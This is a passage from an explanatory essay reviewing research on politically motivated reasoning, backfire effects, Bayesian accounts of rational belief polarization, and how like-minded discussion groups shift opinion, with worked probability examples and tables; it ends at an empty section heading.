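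Identity can affect people's stated beliefs even when they receive no evidence. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of a representative sample of 12,960 Americans to an economic or a cultural conflict, without giving them any news about it. This increased disagreement on a range of political issues by 8% to 35%. They attribute the effect to stereotypes, which amplify existing differences between the groups in conflict. On their account, people can divide along group lines without wanting to protect their standing.

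### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

If people misjudge risks because they don't understand the science, those who understand more of it should agree more. In a 2012 paper, Kahan and colleagues tested this with a survey of 1,540 Americans, who rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 math word problems. Concern about climate change fell very slightly as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy.

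These figures combine two cultural groups with opposite trends. Egalitarian communitarians with higher combined scores for science and numeracy were slightly more concerned (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less concerned (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

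The widening in this famous result was much smaller than the gap itself. Egalitarian communitarians gave climate change an average rating of 7.4 and hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15, a difference of more than four points. The correlations imply that the gap was about one point wider among people with high scores than among people with low scores. The survey is good evidence that ignorance of science doesn't explain the division, but it can't show that skill makes people biased. People who know more science probably also follow politics more closely, and so know better what their own side thinks.

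Climate change and nuclear power may also be unusual. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement across a wide range of contentious scientific issues. Better reasoners were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs, as one would expect if reasoning helps people follow evidence.

Experiments offer a more direct test. Kahan describes one from 2013 in which participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers, and then judged whether it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded somebody is. Some had been told beforehand that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that skeptics do. Participants rated the test as better evidence when they had been told that their own side scored higher. This bias was larger among participants with higher scores, and about equally strong in liberals and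 conservatives.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which participants read tables of data about skin cream and gun control. More numerate participants were better at reading the skin-cream table. They were better at reading the gun-control table only when the right answer suited their politics, so the political divide was widest among the most numerate.

The proposed explanation is that people use their ability selectively. A numerate conservative who glances at the table and gets the impression that gun control has failed would be satisfied and look no further. If the first impression were that gun control had worked, the same person would become suspicious, calculate the percentages and discover the mistake. A less numerate conservative might be just as suspicious but couldn't do the calculation.

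Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four successful replications. One was by two of the original researchers, and another was an Australian study of 504 people that used climate change instead of gun control. By 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues counted only the Australian study as an independent success, against six failures and three mixed results.

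Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the most interesting answer. Stagnaro and colleagues class the outcome as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

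In their own experiment, Connor and colleagues found no sign that numerate people were more polarized, but the test was weak. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford only 746. The numeracy questions were fairly easy, with an average score of more than five out of seven, so it was hard to identify the most able participants. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching the subject online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

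The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues is much harder to dismiss. Kahan had suggested that earlier retests failed because their samples were small and did not represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited about twice as many people as the original study had, from a panel that one of the original authors agreed was representative enough. Numerate people read the tables more accurately, and their advantage was almost exactly the same whether or not the answer suited their politics.

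On gun control, the original topic, the bias appeared larger among less numerate participants, the reverse of the original finding. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in the less numerate half and by only 2 points in the more numerate half, although this difference might be due to chance. Across all five topics, numeracy neither increased nor reduced the bias. The original finding may still hold for some topics or people, but there is no longer good reason to treat it as a general rule.

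It is also unclear how much of the bias is in people's beliefs and how much is only in their answers. Kahan describes an experiment in which Khanna and Sood offered participants money for reading a gun-control table correctly. The payment made numerate people less likely to give politically convenient answers. Another team found that payments reduced partisan differences on factual quizzes, and concluded that many survey respondents answer just to show support for their side. Kahan replies that nobody pays citizens to be right about gun control, so their unpaid answers are a better guide to how they think about politics.

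Kahan's reply is fair about ordinary citizens. But if money leads people to the right answer, they could already have found it. Either they had not tried hard enough or they had preferred not to say it. The bias would then be easier to overcome in people with a strong practical reason to be right.

Professionals often have such a reason, and some evidence suggests that training protects them. In another experiment that Kahan describes, members of the public, law students, lawyers and judges interpreted ambiguous laws. The researchers varied the facts of each case to change whose values a given ruling would appeal to. This influenced the public and the students, but not the lawyers or the judges. Kahan attributes the difference to long experience with similar problems, which teaches professionals to recognize the important features of a new one. He expects the protection to disappear outside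 their field. Even within a field, it may not extend to existential catastrophes, since no expert has seen one.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

People who give unwelcome evidence too little weight should still move toward it, only more slowly than they ought to. In the 1979 experiment, mixed evidence instead seemed to leave students on both sides more convinced than before. But Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the students' own descriptions of how their views had changed.

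In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) confirmed that people favor essays that agree with them and report becoming more extreme about capital punishment after reading both sides. But researchers failed to reproduce this polarization when they measured attitudes directly, according to Velez and Liu's (2024) review of this work in *Confronting Core Issues*. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate people extreme, but not often. They distinguished this from cases in which people who started out neutral were merely forming an opinion.

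Two later studies revived the idea. In 2006, Taber and Lodge reported that many students at Stony Brook University held stronger views on gun control and affirmative action after reading passionate arguments from both sides. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, which they called the backfire effect. In their study of beliefs about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the effect appeared only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue.

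Attempts to find the effect more widely have mostly failed. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and did not find it. Guess and Coppock tested information about gun safety days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and saw little sign of a backlash. A defender of the theory could still object that many participants did not care enough about these subjects to defend their opinions.

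Velez and Liu designed their experiments to answer this objection. Velez, who trained at Stony Brook, recalls in *The Fairest Test* (2026) wanting to give the theory taught there the most generous test possible. Participants named a political issue they cared deeply about and stated their position. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments tailored to that position.

In the first two experiments, people read short arguments for their position, against it, or both. They were biased in judging the arguments, spending longer on the opposing ones and criticizing them more often. Even so, the opposing arguments never hardened their views, and in some conditions made them slightly less certain.

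For the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and had the model write a passionate but civil paragraph against each person's position. Participants' attitudes weakened by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The drop was larger among those who knew more about politics, which again counts against the idea that sophisticated people are the most resistant.

Backfire first appeared in the fourth experiment, when the arguments became hostile. One supporter of free public college, for example, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that people should stop expecting handouts. Because most participants had already scored near the top of the usual attitude scales, leaving little room for their attitudes to harden, Velez and Liu also asked whether people would defend their position in public and make sacrifices to support it. Among 2,017 participants, hostile arguments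 raised both measures by a little under 0.2 points.

The fifth experiment compared the two styles directly in 1,922 people. Civil arguments made them less willing to defend their position. Hostile arguments made them more willing to make sacrifices for it, but this time had no clear effect on their willingness to defend it, so only half of the earlier result held up. Both questions also measure what people would do for a cause, and someone who has just been insulted may want to fight back without becoming more confident of being right.

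Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) instead measured changes in factual beliefs, in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at the political extremes are more rigid than moderates. Supporters of each view designed the studies together. They considered 44 ways of measuring rigidity but agreed on only one, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

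Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favor of each statement, then rated the statement again. One statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Depending on the statement, between 54% and 68% of people raised their rating after reading the evidence, between 11% and 25% lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

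Knowing that someone is conservative, or holds extreme views, is almost no help in predicting whether they will respond to this kind of evidence. In the first study, liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20 points and conservatives by 18. In the second, the figures were 15 and 13. People with more extreme politics also changed their ratings less, but only by about 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity.

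These averages combine statements that people liked with statements they disliked, so they do not show that people gave both the same weight. The changes may also have been too large. In the first study, the evidence was a single sentence attributed to a university, and some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed that the researchers wanted this. Some of the minority who moved the wrong way may have just given a slightly different number the second time. Bowes and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no comparison group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence.

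## Could honest reasoners end up just as divided?

Kahan tests for identity-protective cognition by changing which group a piece of evidence favors. Critics object that this also makes the evidence more or less believable to someone who only wants the truth, so honest reasoners might give the same answers as people protecting their identity.

### One warning, two honest readers

Suppose Nora and Sam both think a new technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the company developing it then warns the public of that danger. Nora thinks companies usually speak up when a danger is real and seldom invent one. Sam suspects that a company with a dangerous product would keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, while one with a harmless product might exaggerate the product's power to impress investors.

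| | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 20% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 3 | 0.75 |
| Estimate after a warning | 25% | 7.7% |
| Estimate after no warning | 5.3% | 11.5% |

Both start with odds of 1 to 9. The warning moves Nora's odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and Sam's to 0.75 to 9, about 7.7%. They moved in opposite directions, though neither misapplied Bayes' rule.

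Leo also started at 10%, but he has no theory about companies. His friends laugh at people who worry about technology, so he finds a reason to dismiss the warning and ends up at 7.7% too. A survey that records only the estimates can't distinguish Leo from Sam. Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change people's minds, because Sam might listen to a source he trusts more, while Leo would look for a reason to dismiss that source too.

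Sam and Leo do differ in the last row of the table. If a warning reassures Sam, the absence of a warning has to worry him slightly, whereas Leo would probably find that reassuring too. But to detect this difference, a researcher would have to ask both men about a case that did not happen.

Something like Sam's reaction may occur in real experiments. Druckman and McGrath describe one in which Republicans read one of eight messages from a former congressman calling for more government action on climate change. None of the messages increased their support for such action, and three reduced it. This looks like motivated reasoning, but it could also be a sensible response, since people who overhear advice meant for their opponents may have good reason to do the opposite. That explanation works better for messages from a Democrat than for messages from a Republican, and the experiment used both.

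### Why the usual experiments can't separate them

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, objected to the two most common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to either the participant's own party or the opposing one. Both designs require excludability, meaning that the change must affect people's reasoning only through their political motives. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits with what people already believe, and changing the party may change how much they trust the source.

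In one experiment, people rated a test of open-mindedness more highly after hearing that their own side did well on it. Someone who sincerely believes that their opponents are closed-minded has reason to doubt a test on which those opponents excel, just as we would doubt a new thermometer that read 40 degrees in boiling water.

An honest reader's opinion of a source can depend on what the source concludes. Suppose two people think a laboratory is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). One thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and the other thinks there is a 90% chance. The laboratory then reports that the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the doubter should now think there is a 26% chance that the laboratory is good, while the believer should think there is a 62% chance. Ratings like these would look biased in an experiment,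 although both people have reasoned correctly.

But the same calculation shows that the doubter should still raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to 21%, even while thinking less of the laboratory, because the report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for both people. Trusting the laboratory less because of its conclusion, and then using that lower trust to discount the same report, would be a mistake because it counts the prior twice. Kahan notes that someone who weighed evidence entirely by their existing belief would never change their mind.

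The objection also applies to evidence that knowledgeable people are the most biased. In a study that Druckman and McGrath discuss, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. This last group may have used what they knew to defend their side. Or they may have had firmer opinions of climate scientists, and so learned little from hearing what those scientists thought.

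None of this shows that people reason honestly, and Druckman and McGrath think there is little clear evidence either way on climate change. A critic can make almost any response look reasonable by assuming the right background beliefs. An explanation based on honest reasoning therefore needs to specify which beliefs people hold and what follows from them, as several formal models do.

### Different background beliefs

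Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can move the beliefs of two people who follow Bayes' rule in opposite directions. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

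Jern and colleagues represent such situations as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which facts affect which others. They assume that both people accept the same diagram, agree on how strong each effect is, and differ only in their priors. If everything that affects the evidence does so through the hypothesis, both people's beliefs must move in the same direction. If something else affects the evidence separately, such as who is playing white, their beliefs can move apart.

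This could explain the results of a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. Supporters may have believed that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, while opponents may have believed that a safe plant doesn't break down. The same event would then be evidence of safety to one group and of danger to the other.

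Jern and colleagues give a fuller model of the experiment in which students read two conflicting studies of the death penalty. Suppose people assume that 90% of studies find the truth if most experts are right, but that researchers' biases reduce this to 50% if most experts are wrong. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, Bob is 80% sure that it does not, and each is 80% sure that most experts disagree with their own view.

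On these assumptions, two studies will conflict half the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% of the time if they are right. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which Alice and Bob each take as support for their own view. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

If the experts are right, 90% of studies will point the same way, and Alice and Bob will both eventually accept the result. If the experts are wrong, the studies will keep splitting evenly, and the two will settle at about 94% and 6%. No further study of crime would bring them together, but a survey of what experts think would do so immediately.

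Jern and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a possible explanation, because nobody asked the students what they assumed about experts. To test whether people can reason this way, the researchers gave 417 people a made-up medical problem. Participants saw how common four diseases were, made a diagnosis, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, Bayes' rule implied that participants should become more confident in their diagnosis, because the result that contradicted it pointed to a very rare disease. Among participants who were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group.

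Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 Americans and got similar figures, 45% and 31%. But on average, people's confidence rose no more than in the control group, so they diverged less than Bayes' rule required. Gelpí and colleagues could best explain the answers by assuming that people consider only about two possibilities at a time.

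They then tried to add a motive by telling some of another 1,206 participants that one of the possible answers would raise their taxes by 5%. This had no detectable effect on how people responded to the test results. That is some evidence against motivated reasoning in general, but an imaginary tax is a poor way to test the effect of friends' disapproval.

### Limited memory

People who share all their reasons can stay divided if they can't remember them all. In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 people discussing one question, such as whether a defendant is guilty, with 500 possible reasons of varying strength, some on each side. At each step, one person told everybody a reason, and everybody understood it and gave it the same weight.

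When the simulated people had unlimited memories, they always came to agree. When they could remember only seven reasons each, they still came to agree if they forgot reasons at random, and agreed faster if they forgot the weakest. But if they first worked out which side their reasons favored overall and then forgot the weakest reason on the other side, they nearly always split into two camps. Only 45 of 1,000 such groups ever agreed on a verdict. No group agreed when each person also received a new reason from outside at every step, so more information made the division worse.

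Singer and colleagues argue that this last way of forgetting is rational. In their example, Ada can remember only four reasons. She has two for a claim, of strength 6 and 7, and two against it, of strength 6 and 8, so she leans slightly against. A new reason of strength 5 in favor makes the claim look likely. If she then forgets her weakest reason, she loses the new one and returns to a conclusion she has just seen to be wrong. If she instead forgets the weakest opposing reason, she keeps the conclusion that the five reasons together supported.

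This works for a single decision, but each time Ada repeats it, her memory becomes less representative. If she knows how she forgets, she should realize that she once had more opposing reasons than she can now recall, and be less confident. The simulated people never make this correction. Ada could also write her reasons down, as professionals who study catastrophic risks do. But a better memory does not remove the problem. When Singer and colleagues let the simulated people remember half of 100 reasons, 68% of the groups still split.

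### Selective scrutiny

People usually look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended this habit in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He argued that someone who searches for other explanations of an unwelcome finding will often discover some, and is then right to give the finding less weight.

But people who search only one side's arguments for flaws know they are doing so, and should expect the other side's arguments to have flaws too and allow for them. If they made the right allowance, they could not predict which way the search would move them, because a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later.

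Another philosopher, Kevin Dorst, argues in *Rational Polarization* that people often can't know what the right allowance is. His example is a puzzle in which the solver sees a string of letters with gaps and has to decide whether any word fits. Suppose a word fits half the time, and solvers find it in half of those cases. A solver who finds a word is certain that one exists. One who finds nothing should, by Bayes' rule, lower their confidence that a word fits from 50% to 33%, which keeps the average across all solvers at 50%.

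But solvers who find nothing may wonder whether they missed something obvious, so Dorst thinks they can reasonably stay close to 50%. If they fall only to 45%, their confidence after searching averages about 59%, so they could have predicted that it would rise. Dorst proves that each search like this can be expected to make a person's beliefs more accurate, yet a long series of them can predictably make two people's beliefs diverge.

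Finding a flaw in an argument is clear evidence against it, but failing to find one is hard to interpret, because the argument may be sound or the reader may have missed the flaw. People who mostly examine their opponents' arguments will therefore drift toward their own side. Dorst's model gives no reason to expect them to agree eventually if they keep choosing what to examine in this way.

A solver who did enough puzzles and checked the answers would learn how often they miss a word, and could then correct for it. Dorst's argument is more convincing for catastrophic risks, because nobody has a list of the flaws people missed in arguments about human extinction.

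Dorst also thinks that most other models of rational division miss the important fact that people can foresee how their own opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion about it, but could have predicted that he would come to share the view held at whichever university he chose. An engineer who expects a job at an AI company to make her less worried about AI is in the same position.

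In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst applies the argument to sets of opinions. Someone with no political views might see no connection between abortion and gun control, yet know that they will probably end up either liberal on both or conservative on both. Ordinary Bayesian reasoners can't expect their beliefs to move in a known direction. Either people who can foresee such changes are making a mistake, or rational people can have beliefs that shift in ways the ordinary theory rules out. Dorst defends the second view, but the foreseeable changes are equally good evidence for the first.

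### Distrust of people who disagree

Alice and Bob started out with different views about experts. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall show how distrust can develop among people who share their evidence and benefit from being right. For example, some doctors might be unsure whether a new treatment works better than the old one. Those who think it does try it on their patients and tell everyone the results. The others stick with the old treatment, so they learn about the new one only from their colleagues.

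If the doctors trusted each other's results, the skeptics would eventually hear enough to change their minds. But in the model, doctors give less weight to results from colleagues who disagree with them, and ignore those who disagree too much. Some doctors learn that the treatment works, while others stop listening before they find out. The division is then permanent, because the only people with new evidence are those the skeptics ignore. In a talk with the same title, O'Connor used doctors' disagreement over chronic Lyme disease as an example.

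*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) extended the model to several unrelated questions. In the model, people who distrusted those with different beliefs formed factions that disagreed about all of them. Something similar might explain why Americans who trusted environmental organizations about climate change also trusted them about nuclear power.

It is sensible to be wary of someone who seems to be wrong about a lot, but people in these models are warier than Bayes' rule allows. Suppose a doctor who slightly favors a treatment has two enthusiastic colleagues, and both report that it failed. The first report makes her doubt the treatment, and her view is now so far from the second colleague's that she ignores the second report. If she had heard the reports in the opposite order, she would have ignored the other one, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer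 in either order. She has also ignored unusually good evidence, since an enthusiast has little reason to invent a failure. The models show that people can divide without caring about their group's approval, but they don't show that perfect reasoners would divide in this way.

### Does division over new issues point to identity?

Kahan concedes that people who keep their opinion after reading contrary evidence may have had strong priors, and that they may ignore an argument because they have heard it many times before. But he thinks new issues can show whether existing beliefs or identity determines how people weigh evidence. If identity does, people should divide along political lines even over a subject on which they have no meaningful beliefs, which existing beliefs could not explain. His evidence is the nanotechnology experiment, in which people divided by worldview over a subject that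 was new to them.

This rules out some explanations, since those participants were not defending a settled opinion about nanotechnology and few of them could have been tired of hearing about it. But they could still have relied on more general opinions, just as Sam needed no prior view of the new technology to distrust the company's warning.

The study by Gelpí and colleagues shows how easily people bring such opinions to a new question. Some participants judged whether human activity or natural geology was making lakes or soil in their state more acidic. The researchers had invented the problem, so nobody could already have had an opinion about it. Liberals and moderates still leaned toward human activity, whatever the background information suggested, while conservatives favored neither cause. The researchers had not planned this comparison and regard it as preliminary, but the result is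 what one would expect if people apply general beliefs to unfamiliar cases.

People also seem unlikely to engage in identity-protective cognition about a new issue. Kahan's explanation depends on people having something to lose by disagreeing with their friends. If hardly anyone has heard of nanotechnology, people's friends have no view of it to disagree with. Kahan could reply that people guess which side their group will take from its position on similar issues. But to make that guess, they would have to notice that nanotechnology resembles nuclear power, and that resemblance would also give an honest reasoner a reason to extend their opinion of nuclear power to nanotechnology.

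Division over new issues is therefore good evidence that people are not only defending opinions they already hold on the subject. It does not favor identity over general beliefs and trust as an explanation, because both would lead to such division.

### Is loyalty to a group's experts a kind of motivated reasoning?

Many honest explanations depend on trust, and people tend to trust those who share their values. Druckman and McGrath point out that this can be a sensible way to find the truth, because an adviser who shares your goals has less reason to mislead you. An environmentalist who believes a conservation group over an energy company may be choosing the more honest adviser, which is not motivated reasoning. But if she believes the group because she would lose friends by doubting it, she is engaging in motivated reasoning, even if she then applies Bayes' rule perfectly to everything the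 group tells her.

The two kinds of trust should respond differently to experience. If she wants the truth, a bad prediction should lower her trust in the conservation group about as much as it would lower her trust in an energy company. She should also believe the group when it reports unwelcome news, such as that a reactor she opposes is safe. If she is protecting her standing, she would excuse the bad prediction, and would reject the report if her friends did. This comparison is hard to make for existential catastrophes, because no source has a track record on them.

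Distrust is also selective. Researchers at the Cultural Cognition Project reject the idea that a general suspicion of science, among the public or among conservatives, explains disputes over particular risks. So if these disputes arise from honest reasoning, people must have some reason to distrust climate scientists but not, say, chemists. They may have heard politicians and commentators they trust accuse climate scientists of having a political agenda. Druckman and McGrath note that the public divided over climate change in much the same way as party leaders did. But this doesn't explain why people trusted those leaders, and an experiment that measures only how people respond to new evidence can't explain it either.

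## What happens to beliefs when like-minded people talk mainly to each other?

Someone who trusts a conservation group over an energy company has probably picked up that trust from friends and colleagues. People also learn from their friends which arguments to take seriously and which dangers to worry about. If most of those friends already agree, talking to each other may push them all toward a more extreme view, even if each person reasons carefully. Experiments have found this shift in some groups but not others.

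### Why discussion can make a group more extreme

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how groups tend to hold a more extreme version of their initial view after discussion. Mildly worried groups become very worried, and mildly skeptical groups become dismissive. Sunstein was most concerned about discussion among like-minded people who talk mainly to each other, which he called enclave deliberation.

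Part of the explanation is that members hear more arguments for one side than for the other. Sunstein's essay *Divided we fell* (2007), reproduced in the magazine *Arthur*, gives the example of a group of people who tend to oppose nuclear power. They will hear many arguments against it and few in favor.

Talking mainly to like-minded people can mislead even those who weigh every argument correctly. Suppose there are six independent arguments that a reactor is dangerous, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and six that it is safe, each with a ratio of 1/2. Someone who started at 50% and heard all twelve would stay at 50%. Now take five people who each know two of the arguments for danger and one for safety, which puts each of them at 67%. Together they know all six arguments for danger but only two for safety, so when they pool what they know, their odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. They have treated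 these eight arguments as a fair sample of all twelve. Real groups may do worse, because they tend to dwell on what most members already know and neglect what only a few know, as Sunstein notes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (Quillette, 2019).

People also become more confident when others agree with them, which is reasonable if the others have checked the matter for themselves. But hearing the same source repeated adds no evidence. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and takes each one as further proof of the headline. Nguyen adds that agreement can be worthless even when nobody copies anybody. If a believer in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they also believe in it, they will agree whether or not the diet works, so their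 agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the diet.

The remaining mechanism is social comparison. People want their group to think well of them, and they judge their own position against everyone else's. A woman who considers herself unusually concerned about a technology may discover in discussion that she is only average, and take a stronger position to stand out again. This is close to identity-protective cognition because it also depends on wanting the group's approval, whereas lopsided arguments and misplaced confidence can mislead people who want only the truth.

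In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested Sunstein's prediction on 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. Sunstein (2009) reports in *Going to Extremes* that participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion, and that many of the conservatives went from fairly neutral to strongly opposed on an international treaty on global warming.

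The answers were anonymous, so people were probably not just going along with the group in public, but they may have wanted their private answers to match what they had just said aloud. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of participants, because people in the same discussion influence each other and so aren't fully independent.

### Who joins and who leaves

The Colorado groups kept the same members throughout the experiment, but most real groups gain and lose members, so a group's average belief can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five friends discuss the probability that a new technology will cause a catastrophe. The two who are least worried get bored or feel unwelcome and leave. Two people who are already worried hear that the group takes the danger seriously and join, so the group's average estimate rises.

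| Member | At first | After two leave | After two join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 5% | | |
| Raj | 10% | | |
| Mei | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Carl | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Dina | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Joan | | | 60% |
| Omar | | | 75% |
| **Average** | **30%** | **45%** | **54%** |

The average has risen from 30% to 54%, although none of the seven people has changed their estimate. If Ivy and Raj then join three skeptics whose estimates are 1%, 1% and 4%, the skeptics' average rises from 2% to 4.2%. A researcher who surveyed both groups before and after would find that both had become more worried on average and that the gap between them had grown from 28 percentage points to about 50. The researcher would have to follow the same individuals to discover that nobody had changed their mind.

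This can happen even if nobody drives Ivy and Raj out. People who conclude that a danger is small have little reason to keep discussing it, so those who study a risk or campaign about it will usually be more worried than people who looked into it and moved on. Skeptics' groups can lose members in a similar way, since people who become alarmed may prefer to work on the danger. The average opinion in either kind of group is therefore weak evidence of what a neutral person would conclude from the arguments.

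Departures can also later change the minds of those who stay. Ivy and Raj were the members most likely to know arguments for safety, so the others hear fewer of those arguments without them. Douglas thought that sects try to stop members leaving by making it look disloyal, but a group that makes doubters uncomfortable without making it hard to leave will end up with few doubters.

### Enclaves that stayed moderate

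Sunstein's account seems to imply that like-minded groups will polarize no matter what they discuss. In 2012, Finnish researchers tested this with 207 people from the Turku area. They used answers to 14 questions to classify people as for or against immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Everyone heard a balanced factual briefing, then spent about four hours, including lunch, in a moderated discussion with rules about respecting others and giving reasons.

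The opponents of immigration who talked in like-minded groups became more favorable to it, not more opposed. On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores are more favorable, their average rose by 0.67 points, and three weeks later it was 1.1 points above where it had started. The average for opponents in mixed groups rose by 1.8 points. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favorable, and the views of supporters in mixed groups did not change.

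The researchers concluded that good rules of discussion can prevent polarization. But a control group of people who only filled in surveys also became more moderate. Scores rose by 0.49 points among its opponents of immigration and fell by 0.51 among its supporters, perhaps because people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the second time. Compared with the control group, like-minded discussion had made opponents more moderate by less than 0.2 points at the end of the day, and supporters more extreme by over half a point. The experiment is better evidence that opponents benefited from hearing the other side than that like-minded talk is harmless.

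Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested the rules in a second Finnish experiment, reported in *Samtal om svenskan*. They put 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups to discuss the status of Swedish in Finland, which some Finns want to reduce. Everyone received the same neutral information, but only some groups, chosen at random, had rules and an active moderator. On a 14-point scale, people in the groups without rules became 0.31 points more extreme on average, while those in the groups with rules became 0.16 points less extreme.

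The difference is about half a point, so the rules had a small effect, but the polarization they prevented was also small. The result also suggests that balanced information isn't enough to prevent polarization, since the Finnish groups without rules received it and polarized anyway. In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), Sunstein had acknowledged that the public deliberations run by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarize, and he credited the setting, in which participants receive material on each issue.

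Fishkin's groups also differ from enclaves because they bring opponents together. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe a long weekend when more than 500 American voters discussed five major issues. Support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, according to Colorado Politics (2026). A change that large is rare in research on political opinion. But few people will ever spend a weekend this way, and those who agree to may be unusually willing to listen.

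Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, found that like-minded groups can even become more accurate when their members see each other's answers. Democrats and Republicans estimated the answers to politically charged factual questions, then could revise their estimates after seeing those of others in their own party. This also brought the two parties' estimates closer together.

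Like-minded people can become more accurate as a group if those who are badly wrong revise their answers more than those who are nearly right. Suppose the true figure is 100 and three partisans estimate 110, 140 and 200, for an average of 150. The first knows the subject and doesn't move. The other two are guessing, and each moves halfway to the average, to 145 and 175. The new average is about 143, which is closer to the truth even though all three belong to the same party and started too high.

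If the person who guessed 200 were the stubborn one, the average would have moved the wrong way. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether contact helps or harms depends on both how people's first guesses are distributed and how much a few members dominate the group.

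Becker also pointed out in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. The participants exchanged numbers rather than speeches, so they had little chance to win admiration by taking a strong position. The questions also had known answers. When a group discusses existential catastrophe, its most confident member may not be the best informed, and the others have no way to check.

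Changing what people read has had less effect than changing how they talk. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that like-minded sources supplied most of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020, although only a small part of it was political news. During that year's presidential election, the researchers reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes, including how extreme their views were and whether they believed false claims.

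The result is strong evidence that a moderate change to a news feed won't soon make adults less polarized. It is weaker evidence about enclaves, because the users kept the same friends, colleagues and television channels. They had also had years to form their opinions, which may persist even after something that caused them is removed.

### Not hearing outsiders and not believing them

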